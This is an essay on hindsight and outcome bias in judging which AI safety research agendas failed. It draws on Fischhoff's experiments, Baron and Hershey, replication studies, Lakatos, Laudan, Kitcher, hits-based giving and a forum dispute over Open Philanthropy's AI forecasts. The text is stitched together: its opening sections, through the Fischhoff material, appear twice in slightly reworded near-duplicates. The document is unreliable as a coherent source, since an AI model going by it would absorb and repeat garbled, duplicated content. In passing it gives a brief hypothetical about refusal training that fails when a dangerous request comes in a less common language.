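# Hindsight bias in judging which AI safety research agendas were unproductive

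## How does knowing the outcome distort judgement of a past decision?

AI safety research, which tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, tends to be organised around agendas. An agenda is a set of problems and methods that several people pursue over years because they expect it to pay off. Some agendas lose their funding and their leading researchers, and people then say the work was a mistake from the start. They are sometimes right, but they already know how the work turned out, and psychologists have argued since the 1970s that knowing an outcome changes how people see the decisions that came before it.

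Critics have passed this kind of verdict, in whole or in part, on work in at least three fields.

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained AI model, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody set by hand. From 2023 on, much of this research focused on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks trained to rewrite a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) as combinations of a few features, ideally ones that people can understand.

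Adversarial robustness research aims to make models work correctly even when people try to make them fail. It focuses on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. The standard example is a photograph with changes too faint for a person to notice, which an image classifier confidently puts in the wrong category.

Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on idealised reasoning and agency, most closely associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A typical problem is how a perfectly rational agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself. Researchers hoped that understanding such agents in theory would help people build safe ones.

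### Two ways to misjudge the same bet

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a past event as more predictable than it was after learning how it turned out. Outcome bias is the tendency to give a decision's outcome more weight than it deserves as evidence of whether the decision was good.

Hindsight bias and outcome bias are easy to confuse. Suppose a laboratory backs a method that, on the evidence available at the time, has a 60% chance of failing, and the method fails. A reviewer with hindsight bias thinks the chance of failure must have looked more like 85%. A reviewer with outcome bias accepts the 60% but rates the decision lower because the method failed, which nobody could have known when the decision was made. Had the method worked, the same reviewer would have called the decision sensible. One person can have both biases.

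### Fischhoff's readers and the Gurkha war

The classic evidence on hindsight bias comes from Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). Fischhoff gave students in Israel a 150-word account of an episode they were unlikely to know, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas were few, but they were brave and knew how to use their mountains. The older British commanders were used to fighting on the plains, and British officers learned caution only after some serious setbacks.

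One group of students read just this. Four other groups read the same account with a final sentence that stated how the war ended, and each of these groups got a different ending, so three of the four got a false one. Everybody then estimated, in the light of the passage, how probable each of the four endings had been. With 20 students in each group, the average estimates were:

| Ending | Estimate by students who learned no ending | Estimate by students who learned that this ending happened |
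| --- | --- | --- |
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The British won, but students who believed the Gurkhas had won also thought the passage had pointed to that outcome.

Fischhoff ran six versions of this experiment on four events (the others were a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy cases). In all 24 comparisons, students who had learned an ending gave it a higher probability than students who hadn't. The gap averaged 10.8 percentage points, and the proportional increase was largest for the endings that had looked least likely beforehand.

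The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. Hebrew-speaking students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of the officers' hard-won caution at 5.78 on a seven-point scale. Those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11, and those who didn't know the ending rated it 4.28. I think this part of the experiment bears most on research, because someone reviewing a dropped agenda also has a long list of early facts and must decide which of them were warnings.

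## How does knowing the outcome distort judgement of a past decision?

AI safety researchers try to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse, or the pursuit of aims their makers never intended. They tend to gather around research agendas, which are sets of problems and methods that several people pursue over years, with reasons for expecting them to produce results. Some agendas lose their funding and leading researchers, and before long somebody says the whole line of work was a mistake from the start. That judgement is sometimes right, but whoever makes it already knows how the work turned out, and psychologists have argued since the 1970s that knowing an outcome changes how people see the decisions that came before it.

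Critics have passed this kind of verdict, in whole or in part, on work in at least three fields.

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained AI model, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody set by hand. From 2023 on, much of the effort went into sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks trained to rewrite a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) as combinations of a few features, ideally ones people can understand.

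Adversarial robustness research aims to make models work reliably even when people try to make them fail. It focuses on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. In the textbook case, an image classifier confidently miscategorizes a photograph because of changes too faint for a person to notice.

Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on idealised reasoning and agency, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the organisation best known for it. A typical problem is how a perfectly rational agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself. Researchers hoped that understanding such agents in theory would help people build safe ones.

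### Two ways to misjudge the same bet

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable than it was, once one knows how it turned out. Outcome bias is the tendency to let a decision's outcome affect one's judgement of its quality more than it should, given what the outcome reveals about the decision.

Hindsight bias distorts a reviewer's estimate of how likely an outcome was, while outcome bias can distort their rating of the decision even when that estimate is accurate. Suppose a laboratory backs a method that, on the evidence available at the time, has a 60% chance of failing, and the method fails. A reviewer with hindsight bias thinks the chance of failure must have looked more like 85%. A reviewer with outcome bias accepts the 60% figure and would have called the decision sensible if the method had worked, but rates it lower because the method failed. One reviewer can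 have both biases.

### Fischhoff's readers and the Gurkha war

The classic evidence on hindsight bias comes from a 1975 paper by Baruch Fischhoff, *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, reprinted as Fischhoff (2003). He gave students in Israel a 150-word account of an episode they were unlikely to know, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. In that account, the Gurkhas were few but brave, and the mountains suited their way of fighting. The older British commanders were used to the plains, and their officers learned caution only after some sharp reverses.

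One group of students read just this. Four other groups read the same account with a final sentence that stated how the war ended, and each of these groups got a different ending, so three of the four got a false one. Everybody then estimated, in the light of the passage, how probable each of the four endings had been. With 20 students in each group, the average estimates were:

| Ending | Students who learned no ending | Students who learned that this ending happened |
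| --- | --- | --- |
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The British won, but students who wrongly believed the Gurkhas had won also thought the passage had pointed to that outcome.

Fischhoff ran six versions of this experiment on four events (the others were a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy cases), for 24 comparisons in total. In all 24, students who had learned an ending gave it a higher probability than students who hadn't. The gap averaged 10.8 percentage points, and the proportional increase was largest for the endings that had looked least likely beforehand.

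The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. Students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of the officers' hard-won caution at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 among those who knew no ending. This may be the paper's most useful finding for anyone judging research, because a reviewer of a dropped agenda also has to decide which of many early facts were warnings.

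Fischhoff acknowledges that the students may have been learning something from the ending. A judge who has seen four wars exactly like this one, two of them won by the Gurkhas, should put the probability of a Gurkha victory above 50% after hearing that they won a fifth. In his second experiment, he therefore had 80 students read the accounts with an ending attached and answer as they would have without knowing it, so that anything they learned from the ending should not have affected their answers. In 13 of 16 comparisons, they still gave the ending they had read a higher probability than readers who had not been told the ending, by 9.2 points on average. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed what other students, who did not know the ending, had answered. They overestimated the probability those students had given it in 14 of 16 comparisons, by 8.7 points on average.

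Telling people to ignore the outcome made a difference of only a point or two, which was not statistically significant. Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) likewise emphasizes that people are right to let an event change their view of the world, and that the bias comes from failing to notice how much their view has changed.

### Misremembered, inevitable, foreseeable

In *How many hindsight biases are there*, a study of how people look back on political elections, Blank, Nestler and colleagues split hindsight bias into three parts that are at least partly independent: misremembering one's own forecast, the impression that the event had to happen, and the impression that one could have foreseen it.

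The memory distortion is the easiest to demonstrate, provided someone kept the forecasts. Just before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed hadn't.

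The impression that an outcome was inevitable arises differently. According to *I knew it all along*, a later account that builds on the work of Blank and colleagues, people who know an outcome give more weight to the earlier facts that fit it and less to those that don't. This gives them a causal story that leads only to that outcome, and they don't notice that they built it by working back from the outcome.

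An outcome can be inevitable without being foreseeable, and this happens more easily in research than in elections. If a mathematical conjecture is false, it was false when it was proposed, and every attempt to prove it was bound to fail. The same is true, more loosely, of many questions about whether a technique can work on neural networks. "It was never going to work" may therefore be true without being a criticism of the people who tried. A critic who wants to fault them has to claim that the failure was foreseeable, and say who could have known and from what evidence.

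### Baron and Hershey's patients and gamblers

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested whether people judge a decision fairly when they are told the original odds. In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition, with chest pain that has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies.

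Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania rated the decision itself, "the quality of thinking that went into it", on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). They gave the physician 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died. Across seven such pairs of cases, the successful version scored 0.70 higher on average. But in 46% of the individual comparisons a student gave both versions the same mark, and in 9% the unsuccessful version got the higher mark.

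After the experiment, Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count in judging a decision. Seven said no and one was unsure. As a group, the seven had still favoured decisions that turned out well, and so had each of the four who said they had paid no attention to outcomes.

In ordinary life, it is reasonable to treat a patient's death as some evidence about the physician, who may have overlooked something or known something that the description leaves out. Baron and Hershey tried to rule out this inference in a later experiment. They specified that the physician only advised the patient, that other staff of a large hospital operated, that the death rate was the hospital's own, and that no further relevant information existed. They also excluded the ratings of anyone who thought that outcomes should count. The bias shrank to 2.9 points on a scale from −30 to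 30 but remained statistically significant.

Their cleanest case is a simple gamble. A man chooses between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel. When he gambled and won, 40 students rated his decision 7.5 on average, on the same 60-point scale. When he gambled and lost, they rated it −6.5. The outcome of the option he rejected also affected the ratings. When he took the safe $200, they rated that same choice 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have paid nothing, and 9.3 if it would have paid $300. Similarly, a funder who backed one research agenda will look worse if a rival agenda flourished elsewhere than if the rival flopped.

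### How well the findings have held up

The evidence for outcome bias has held up. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated Baron and Hershey's heart operation experiment online in a preregistered study of 692 people. Baron and Hershey's students had seen both versions of each case, and many said they had remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. Aiyer and colleagues therefore showed each person only one version, which is also closer to real life, where a decision has a single outcome. Ratings of the decision differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations between success and failure, around or above the 0.8 that psychologists usually call large. Among people who said the outcome should not count, the difference was 0.64, but there were so few of them that the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08.

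Hindsight bias has a more mixed record. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment, in which people were told to ignore the ending, with 890 people and found a clear effect of 0.60 standard deviations. In *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference; when they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was 0.12. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's public atlas of replications, lists another failure from 2024. Its description closely matches the Brazilian study, including the interest in depressive symptoms, so the two may well be one project, and counting it as a second failure would be a mistake.

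*The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17. That corresponds to roughly 0.35 standard deviations when the groups are of equal size, close to the 0.39 that *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) found across 95 studies. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham also found that the effect varies with how familiar people are with the task and is unusually large for almanac-style general-knowledge questions. They suspected that the bias comes mainly from how people think and less from their motives. If so, critics who have nothing against a research agenda are also susceptible.

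The average effect of hindsight bias is modest, and learning an outcome doesn't make everyone see it as certain. Of Fischhoff's students who learned an ending, only about 2% called it 100% certain. The average comes mostly from short, artificial tasks, and none of the experiments described here asked scientists to judge an agenda in their own field, where the effect might be smaller or much larger.

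### Why research is exposed

In laboratory experiments, the reviewer knows only one thing the decision maker didn't, the outcome, but outside the laboratory the reviewer usually knows much more. In 1970 the American historian David Hackett Fischer coined the term "historian's fallacy" for the error of assuming that people in the past saw events from the same point of view, and with the same information, as those who analyse them later. His example was the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, which many people thought the United States should have predicted from the warning signs. Roberta Wohlstetter, whose book on the attack Fischer drew on, had shown how many other signs pointed elsewhere at the time. "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear", she wrote. In *Hindsight bias*, a chapter opening in one of his later books, Fischhoff credits her study as a strong influence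 on his experiments. Fischer accepted the use of hindsight but objected to forgetting that people in the past didn't have it.

Hindsight bias can distort someone's judgement of a past decision even when they know that less information was available at the time. It differs from the historian's fallacy, which is an error in an argument that a reader can sometimes spot in the text, as when an author cites a result from 2025 to show that a choice made in 2022 was careless.

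The paper or proposal that launches a research agenda argues that the direction is promising, but it hardly ever gives a probability of success or a date by which to expect it. The Nixon study could detect misremembering only because people's original estimates were on file. When a researcher says in 2026 that she always had doubts about some line of work, there is usually no record to check this against, and she may sincerely believe it.

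Most research ideas do not do what their inventors hoped, so someone who predicts failure for every new agenda will be right most of the time without knowing anything about any of them. People will later remember the correct predictions about famous failures. These would be better evidence of foresight if the sceptic had given the actual reason the agenda failed and had been less sceptical of the agendas that worked. Every agenda of any size also draws objections from its first day, about its cost, its scale and whether its goal is the right one. If it fails, one or two of these objections will turn out to have been correct and will stand out as Wohlstetter's signals did, while the rest are forgotten.

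Finally, people who judge a past research agenda have usually learned the field after the results came in. A student who takes up interpretability today often learns what a sparse autoencoder is and what people have found wrong with it from the same paper, so she has no earlier opinion to recall. Even people who were there at the time are affected by what they have learned since, including things unrelated to the decision itself. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes experiments by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur (2023) in which people estimated values for a set of objects, learned some of the true values, and then recalled their first estimates. Their recalled estimates shifted towards the true values even when the values they had learned belonged to other objects in the same domain. They also became better at estimating values for objects they had never seen.

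Going by that last result, the bias is hard to train away, because it came together with real learning. Chen and colleagues found a related effect when they repeated a 1977 study by Slovic and Fischhoff. Participants read how an experiment worked, and some also learned a result. Those who knew a result were surer that it would come up again. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* gives the effect size as 0.40 standard deviations, among 608 people. A researcher who reads that a method did worse than a simpler one in somebody's tests is in much the same position. The result soon seems predictable, even to people who a year earlier would have expected the method to win.

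## What separates a misdirected agenda from a reasonable bet that failed?

People who call an agenda a mistake from the start may mean that the problem wasn't worth solving, that the method never had much chance, that too many people worked on the agenda, or that the researchers ignored bad news. Each complaint needs its own evidence, and arguments about dropped agendas often go unresolved because the two sides have different complaints in mind. A reviewer can avoid this by assessing each complaint separately.

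- Was the problem well chosen? If solving it would have done little for safety, the agenda was misdirected even if its methods worked perfectly.
- Were the odds fair on the evidence available then? People who back an agenda have some idea of its chances, even if they never write it down, and that idea may or may not have been reasonable given what they could have known.
- Was the investment the right size? A method that deserves five researchers may not deserve sixty.
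- Did the researchers respond to evidence as it came in? An agenda can start sensibly and then run for years after the results have turned against it.

Suppose five people spend a year on a new way to train models to refuse dangerous requests. The problem matters, and an early experiment goes well. Sixty more people join. In the third year, somebody finds that the models comply when the request is in a less common language. The finding doesn't count against the first five, who made a small bet on a promising idea. It may count against the sixty, if trying another language was an obvious check that nobody had run before they joined. Anyone who carries on in the fourth year without addressing the finding makes a separate mistake.

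An agenda was misdirected if the evidence available at the time counted against its aim, size or continuation. It was a reasonable bet if people could defend it on that evidence. Neither definition depends on the outcome, though the outcome can be a clue to which one applies.

### Expected value and hits-based giving

People usually defend a long shot by its expected value, the average of its possible results weighted by their probabilities. Karnofsky (2016) made this case in *Hits-based giving* on behalf of Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker he then led, which has funded a great deal of AI safety research and is now called Coefficient Giving. He compared two imaginary $1 million grants, one certain to prevent 500 premature deaths and the other with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. He considered them equally promising, because 10% of 5,000 is 500, and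 he was willing to back work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the potential benefit was large enough.

Holden Karnofsky suspected that philanthropy, like venture capital, is a "hits business" in which a few enormous successes make up for many failures. One of his examples was the Rockefeller Foundation's support for agricultural research, which many people think started the Green Revolution, a rise in crop yields often credited with saving over a billion people from starvation.

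A funder who thinks this way deliberately gives up some ordinary safeguards. Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy wouldn't insist on strong evidence or a high chance of success, and wouldn't defer to expert opinion, although he would take it as a bad sign if no expert agreed. If a critic later objects that the evidence was thin and most experts had doubts, the funder can reply that everybody knew this when the grant was made. To show that the grant was a mistake, the critic has to show that success was less likely, or would have been worth less, than the funder could reasonably have believed.

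Expected value also helps determine how much to spend on a bet, because extra money usually does less good than the first money did. Suppose that a second million spent on Karnofsky's risky grant would raise the chance of success from 10% to 11%. It would prevent 50 deaths on average, a tenth as many as the first million, and would do far more good if spent on the safe grant. The risky project is then a sound choice at $1 million but wasteful at $2 million, even though its aim and method are the same. So showing that an agenda was worth trying doesn't answer the objection that too many people worked on it.

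Good long shots and bad ones look much the same from outside. Karnofsky expected outsiders to see many of his best grants as poor decisions based on speculation and thin evidence, and he admitted there was a real risk that they were right. But he described some differences that others can observe. People making a serious bet say how unsure they are and work hard to understand the case against it, while arrogant people talk as if they were certain. With his ideal grant, the staff member who proposed it had already thought about the ways it might fail before he asked. A reviewer can therefore check whether, before the results came in, the agenda's backers had discussed the objection that proved correct.

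### How much does one failure reveal?

If most good bets fail, a reviewer can't learn much about whether a bet was good from the fact that it failed. Suppose, for illustration, that good agendas succeed 10% of the time and poor ones 1% of the time, and that a reviewer initially thinks an agenda is equally likely to be good or poor. Out of 200 such agendas, 100 would be good, and 90 of those would fail, along with 99 of the poor ones. A failed agenda therefore has a 90 in 189 chance of being good, or about 48%, which is only about two percentage points below the reviewer's initial estimate.

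Success is far more informative than failure. Of the 200 agendas, ten good ones and one poor one will succeed, so a successful agenda has about a 91% chance of being good.

The general rule is Bayes' theorem in its odds form. The reviewer takes the odds that the agenda was good and multiplies them by

P(what happened, if the agenda was good) / P(what happened, if it was poor).

This ratio is 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, for a failure and 0.10/0.01, or 10, for a success. When there are several independent attempts, the reviewer multiplies by the ratio for each outcome. The attempts can be separate tries within one agenda, or several agendas picked by a funder who is either good or poor at picking them.

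| What happened | Ratio | Chance that the agenda, or the funder's judgement, was good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 1 | 50% |
| One failure | 0.91 | 48% |
| Ten independent failures | 0.39 | 28% |
| Nine failures and one success | 4.2 | 81% |
| One success | 10 | 91% |

A funder whose independent bets each have a 10% chance of success will see ten straight failures about 35% of the time, so even ten failures in a row don't show that the judgement behind them was bad.

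Projects within one agenda are often not independent, because they share an assumption. If that assumption is false, they all fail, and a reviewer learns little more from ten failures than from one.

How much a failure counts against an agenda also depends on what its backers promised. Suppose they presented it as likely to work, and we take that to mean that good agendas of this kind succeed 80% of the time and poor ones 20%. A failure then cuts the chance that the agenda was good from 50% to 20%. Researchers who oversold their work therefore lose much more when it fails than those who were frank about long odds, which seems fair.

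A reviewer can usually learn more from how the researchers worked than from the fact that their agenda failed. Suppose poor agendas are three times as likely as good ones to leave a serious objection to their main assumption unanswered. If the reviewer finds such an objection, the chance that the agenda was good falls from 50% to 25%, a larger drop than ten independent failures would cause. But hindsight bias affects this step too. Like Fischhoff's students, a reviewer who knows the outcome may give too much weight to whatever fits it, including an ordinary objection.

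### When should researchers give up?

Even if a research agenda had fair odds at the start, that doesn't determine when researchers should abandon it. Philosophers of science have argued about when to stop for more than fifty years. Karl Popper held that scientists should reject a theory once observation contradicts it. Imre Lakatos replied that good scientists often keep such theories, and are often right to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, one of his main examples was Mercury, whose orbit shifts in a way that Newton's theory couldn't account for. Astronomers knew this for decades but kept Newton's theory until Einstein's replaced it. Copernicus's theory that the Earth goes round the Sun had a similar problem. It implied that the nearer stars should appear to change position over the year, but nobody observed this for almost three centuries after he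 published it in 1543, because the change was too small for the instruments.

Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, proposed judging whole research programmes instead of single theories. A programme is a series of theories that share a "hard core" of central claims. A "protective belt" of further assumptions, such as the number of planets or the precision of the telescopes, surrounds the core. When a prediction fails, researchers keep the core and change something in the belt. An AI safety agenda has a similar structure. Its core might be the claim that people can understand what happens inside a model, and its belt would include the choice of model, the dataset size and the scoring method.

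Since researchers can always change the belt, Lakatos needed a way to tell useful changes from excuses. He called a programme progressive if each new version predicts something surprising that neither the previous version nor any rival did, and if some of these predictions come true. He called it degenerating if the new versions predict nothing new, or if their new predictions keep failing. Newton's programme was progressive when Edmond Halley used it to predict decades ahead when and where a comet would return. Lakatos thought Marxism was degenerating. Marxists had predicted that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrialised country, and when it came in Russia, they explained it afterwards.

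Lakatos's condition about rivals is especially useful for judging AI research. By his standard, an agenda earns no credit for a result that a much simpler method also produces. He later accepted his colleague Elie Zahar's amendment that a programme can also earn credit for explaining an already known fact, as long as nobody designed its core for that purpose. Einstein's theory, for example, gets credit for explaining Mercury's orbit because he built it to solve other problems.

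Lakatos also had a standard for research that makes no predictions. He applied it to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who set out to show how far facts can confirm scientific theories. This required solving smaller problems, which raised smaller ones still. Carnap solved many of them, so the work looked busy and successful to those involved. Lakatos thought it had drifted from an exciting question to technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. He had no objection to drift that leads to a more interesting problem, but in the worst cases researchers end up working on "no other problems but those which one has oneself created". This is a useful warning sign in mathematical research on AI safety, where there is often no experiment that could fail.

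Lakatos didn't regard any of these verdicts as final. A degenerating programme can recover, and he thought its fate could be judged only in hindsight. In 1974, for example, Peter Urbach argued, with Lakatos's active help, that attempts to explain group differences in IQ scores by environment were a degenerating programme compared with attempts to explain them by heredity. Thirteen years later, James Flynn showed that children and grandchildren had scored much higher than earlier generations of the same populations. Heredity couldn't explain these gains, and the environmental programme became the stronger of the two.

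Paul Feyerabend objected to this in an essay for *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*. He argued that a rule for abandoning degenerating programmes has practical force only if it comes with a time limit. Without one, researchers can always justify continuing, because a bad patch may turn out to be the start of a long advance. But any time limit is arbitrary. If researchers may wait five years for a recovery, it's hard to say why they may not wait six. Feyerabend concluded that Lakatos had ended up giving scientists no advice.

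Lakatos more or less accepted the point about advice. In *The History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions* (1971), he wrote that people may rationally stick with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, provided they admit its poor record and don't fool themselves about the risk. He added that journals may refuse to publish their papers and foundations may refuse to fund them. By this standard, a researcher who kept working on an old agenda on her own time, and said openly that results had been bad, did nothing wrong, but a funder who kept supporting a large team needs a stronger justification.

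Feyerabend's objection still applies to the funder, who has to stop paying at some point and has no general rule for choosing when. The funder can do without one if the people running an agenda set a limit for it when they start, such as "if the method doesn't beat the simple alternative on these three tasks within two years, we'll halve the team". The two years are arbitrary, but a later reviewer can check the agenda against a commitment the researchers made before they knew the results.

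### Working on a theory without believing it

The central idea of a failed agenda may have been implausible, as critics often argue, without this counting against the people who worked on it. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher of science Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory and pursuing it. Accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true, and Laudan thought scientists should accept the one that has done best overall at solving problems, after subtracting the difficulties it has created. Pursuing a theory means spending time developing it, which can be rational even when it has solved far fewer problems than its rival, if it is currently solving them faster. Galileo's physics at first explained much less than Aristotle's, but it was improving quickly and deserved attention.

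By this standard, a researcher can spend three years on an idea she thinks is probably false, and if it turns out to be false, that doesn't show she chose badly. She would be at fault if she told others it was established or kept them from comparing it with rivals. Laudan's rule also has a weakness: an agenda may progress quickly early on because researchers solve the easy problems first. A reviewer looking back at two good years followed by three bad ones can't always tell whether the people who joined in year two should have expected the slowdown.

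In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), Philip Kitcher considered the question for a scientific community rather than an individual. He imagined scientists choosing between methods for solving the same problem. If each picks the method with the best chance of success, they all pick the same one, and nobody is working on an alternative in case it fails.

As a made-up example, suppose ten researchers want to solve a problem. If all ten use the leading method, they have a 60% chance of success. If only eight use it, the chance is still 57%. The other two try an unpopular method that gives them a 15% chance. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.43 × 0.85), or about 63%. The community does better with the split, even though the two who left chose a method that looks worse to them individually and fails 85% of the time. Kitcher also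 argued that ambition can help bring about the split, because a researcher who wants credit has a reason to avoid a crowded approach.

An agenda can therefore have had poor odds and still have deserved some people, but only a few. If eight of the ten had gone to the 15% method, the same reasoning would count against that split. The approaches also have to be different enough that one can work when the other fails, and a community where everyone moves to the same new idea every two years gets little of this benefit.

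### Can people excuse any failure this way?

The arguments above could be used to excuse any failed project. Its backers can say they always knew it was a long shot. If critics say the evidence was weak, the backers can cite hits-based giving, and if critics say the theory was implausible, they can cite Laudan. These excuses don't show that the bet was reasonable, because backers with bad judgement could make them as easily as backers with good judgement.

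One way to refute the excuse is to look at a track record. A funder's claim that each grant has a 10% chance of a big success can be tested if there are enough grants. If the claim is true, 50 independent grants will all fail only about once in 200 times. If each grant has a 1% chance instead, they will all fail about 60% of the time. After seeing 50 failures, a reviewer who initially considered the two figures equally likely should put the chance that the funder was right below 1%.

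Somebody has to count the hits, which is hard because people disagree about what a hit is and research can take decades to pay off. Eight months after Karnofsky's essay came out, Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposed a study to count them and offered $1,500 to whoever carried it out. Funders do check themselves in other ways. In *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, Karnofsky compared Open Philanthropy's progress with the goals it had set a year earlier. But the main goal had been to make more grants, and meeting that goal doesn't show whether the grants were good.

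A track record can't help judge an agenda that is tried only once, so the best check is what its backers wrote before they knew the result. Suppose they wrote in 2019 that the method had perhaps a one in ten chance of working, that the main risk was its cost, and that they would stop if it couldn't handle larger models. A reviewer can compare these statements with the facts available at the time and with what the researchers did later, and may find any of them unreasonable. If the backers instead wrote that the method would obviously work, they can't later claim to have seen it as a long shot.

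Hits-based giving fits poorly with this check. Karnofsky warned that staff might avoid good grants if they had to make a convincing public case for each one, so his organisation separated the decision from the publication. Staff recommended grants in internal documents, which other people later rewrote for the public. He still wanted the public version to give the main arguments for and against, the most important premises, and how a reader might come to agree or disagree with confidence. Outsiders can check the published case, but the internal document would be better evidence, because its author wrote it to persuade the people who made the decision.

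When there is neither a track record nor a written reason, a reviewer has little evidence beyond the failure itself. On the numbers above, the chance that the agenda was a good bet is then 48%, so there is almost as little support for calling it a reasonable bet as for calling it a mistake from the start.

### The dispute over Open Philanthropy's forecasts

In December 2025, a long argument on two internet forums showed how differently people judge the same past work. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025) started it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had been telling people in private that Open Philanthropy had bad beliefs about how soon powerful AI would arrive and how likely it was to ruin humanity. He thought it had reached them by invalid reasoning and let them control its funding, and he invited others to prove him wrong.

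He had two reports by Open Philanthropy staff in mind. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that transforms the economy, partly by comparison with biology, such as the computation that animal brains performed over the whole of evolution. Her median date for such an AI was about 2050. Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI at around 5%.

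In an early reply, Owen Cotton-Barratt asked whether Yudkowsky wanted people to dispute what the beliefs had been or whether they were bad. He also asked by what standard anyone should call them bad when nobody yet knows the truth. He saw the reports as honest attempts to work out the answer in public, which he thought was useful even where they were wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that the staff had been earnest, but thought this didn't excuse them. He thought they hadn't realised how hard it is to keep what funders and friends like to hear from influencing one's forecasts.

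Others tried to judge the forecasts by their accuracy, which proved difficult. The user titotal pointed out that neither the arrival of such AI nor the ruin had happened yet. Matthew Barnett noted that Cotra had set an extreme bar, software that would make the world economy grow about ten times faster, by 20% to 30% a year, and that Barnett's own median for this was still around 2045. On LessWrong, where *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* also appeared, a commenter applied the same test to Yudkowsky, whose half-joking remarks over the years implied that an AI able to kill everyone would come by about 2028 to 2030. The commenter thought these remarks would prove more accurate than Cotra's forecast only if such an AI came before 2037.

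Comparing the forecasts with what other informed people believed at the time gives mixed evidence. Toby Ord reported that in 2017 he asked eight staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, for their median dates for human-level AI. Their answers ranged from 2024 to 2079, with a median of 2034, so well-informed people were giving much earlier dates three years before Cotra's report. On the other hand, a LessWrong commenter recalled that Cotra's report had expected someone to spend $1 billion on training a single model by 2025. Open Philanthropy was bolder in this than a panel of forecasters with strong records, who in 2022 had put the highest figure for 2024 at $35 million.

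Yudkowsky cared more about the reasoning than about the dates. He called the biological comparisons absurd on their face, and he could point to a critique he had published in December 2021, a year before ChatGPT changed many people's expectations. Most people who claim foresight have no dated objection like this. The critique shows that someone had made the case against the method, but not that the case was strong enough that Open Philanthropy should have accepted it. Some who read it then weren't convinced, and still aren't.

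One of these people had worked at a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded. He granted that the argument from biology was "kind of a crazy argument in some absolute sense", but thought all the others were worse. Another commenter asked whether it wasn't a mistake to invest heavily in such an argument, even if it was the best available. The first replied that it would usually be a mistake to adopt its probabilities directly or to stop looking for better arguments, but that acting on it could still be right, because people have to decide somehow and doing nothing is also a decision. The second objected that one can find a crazy argument for almost any date, so finding one for a particular date should hardly change anybody's mind. Fair odds are hardest to judge in cases like this, where nobody has good evidence and people disagree about how much weight bad evidence deserves.

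The most detailed defence came from someone who had overseen Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, almost certainly Karnofsky. He conceded that in 2021 he had thought transformative AI was about as likely as not by 2060, whereas he now thought it more likely than not by about 2031. He wrote that whether his earlier view was bad depends on how foreseeable the change was, but he denied that the quality of his forecast settled whether his decisions had been bad. He argued that a trader can make good trades without a precise forecast of a stock's price, and he had believed that a chance of at least 10% by 2036 was reason enough to act urgently. He had also spent a lot of time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if only ten, five or three years remained.

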